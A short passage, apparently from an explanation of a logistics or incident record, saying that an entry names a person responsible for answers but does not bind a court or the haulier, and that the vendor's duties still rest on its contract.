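The entry names a person who must have the answers before anyone tries to assign blame. It does not bind a court or the haulier, and the vendor's obligations still depend on its contract.
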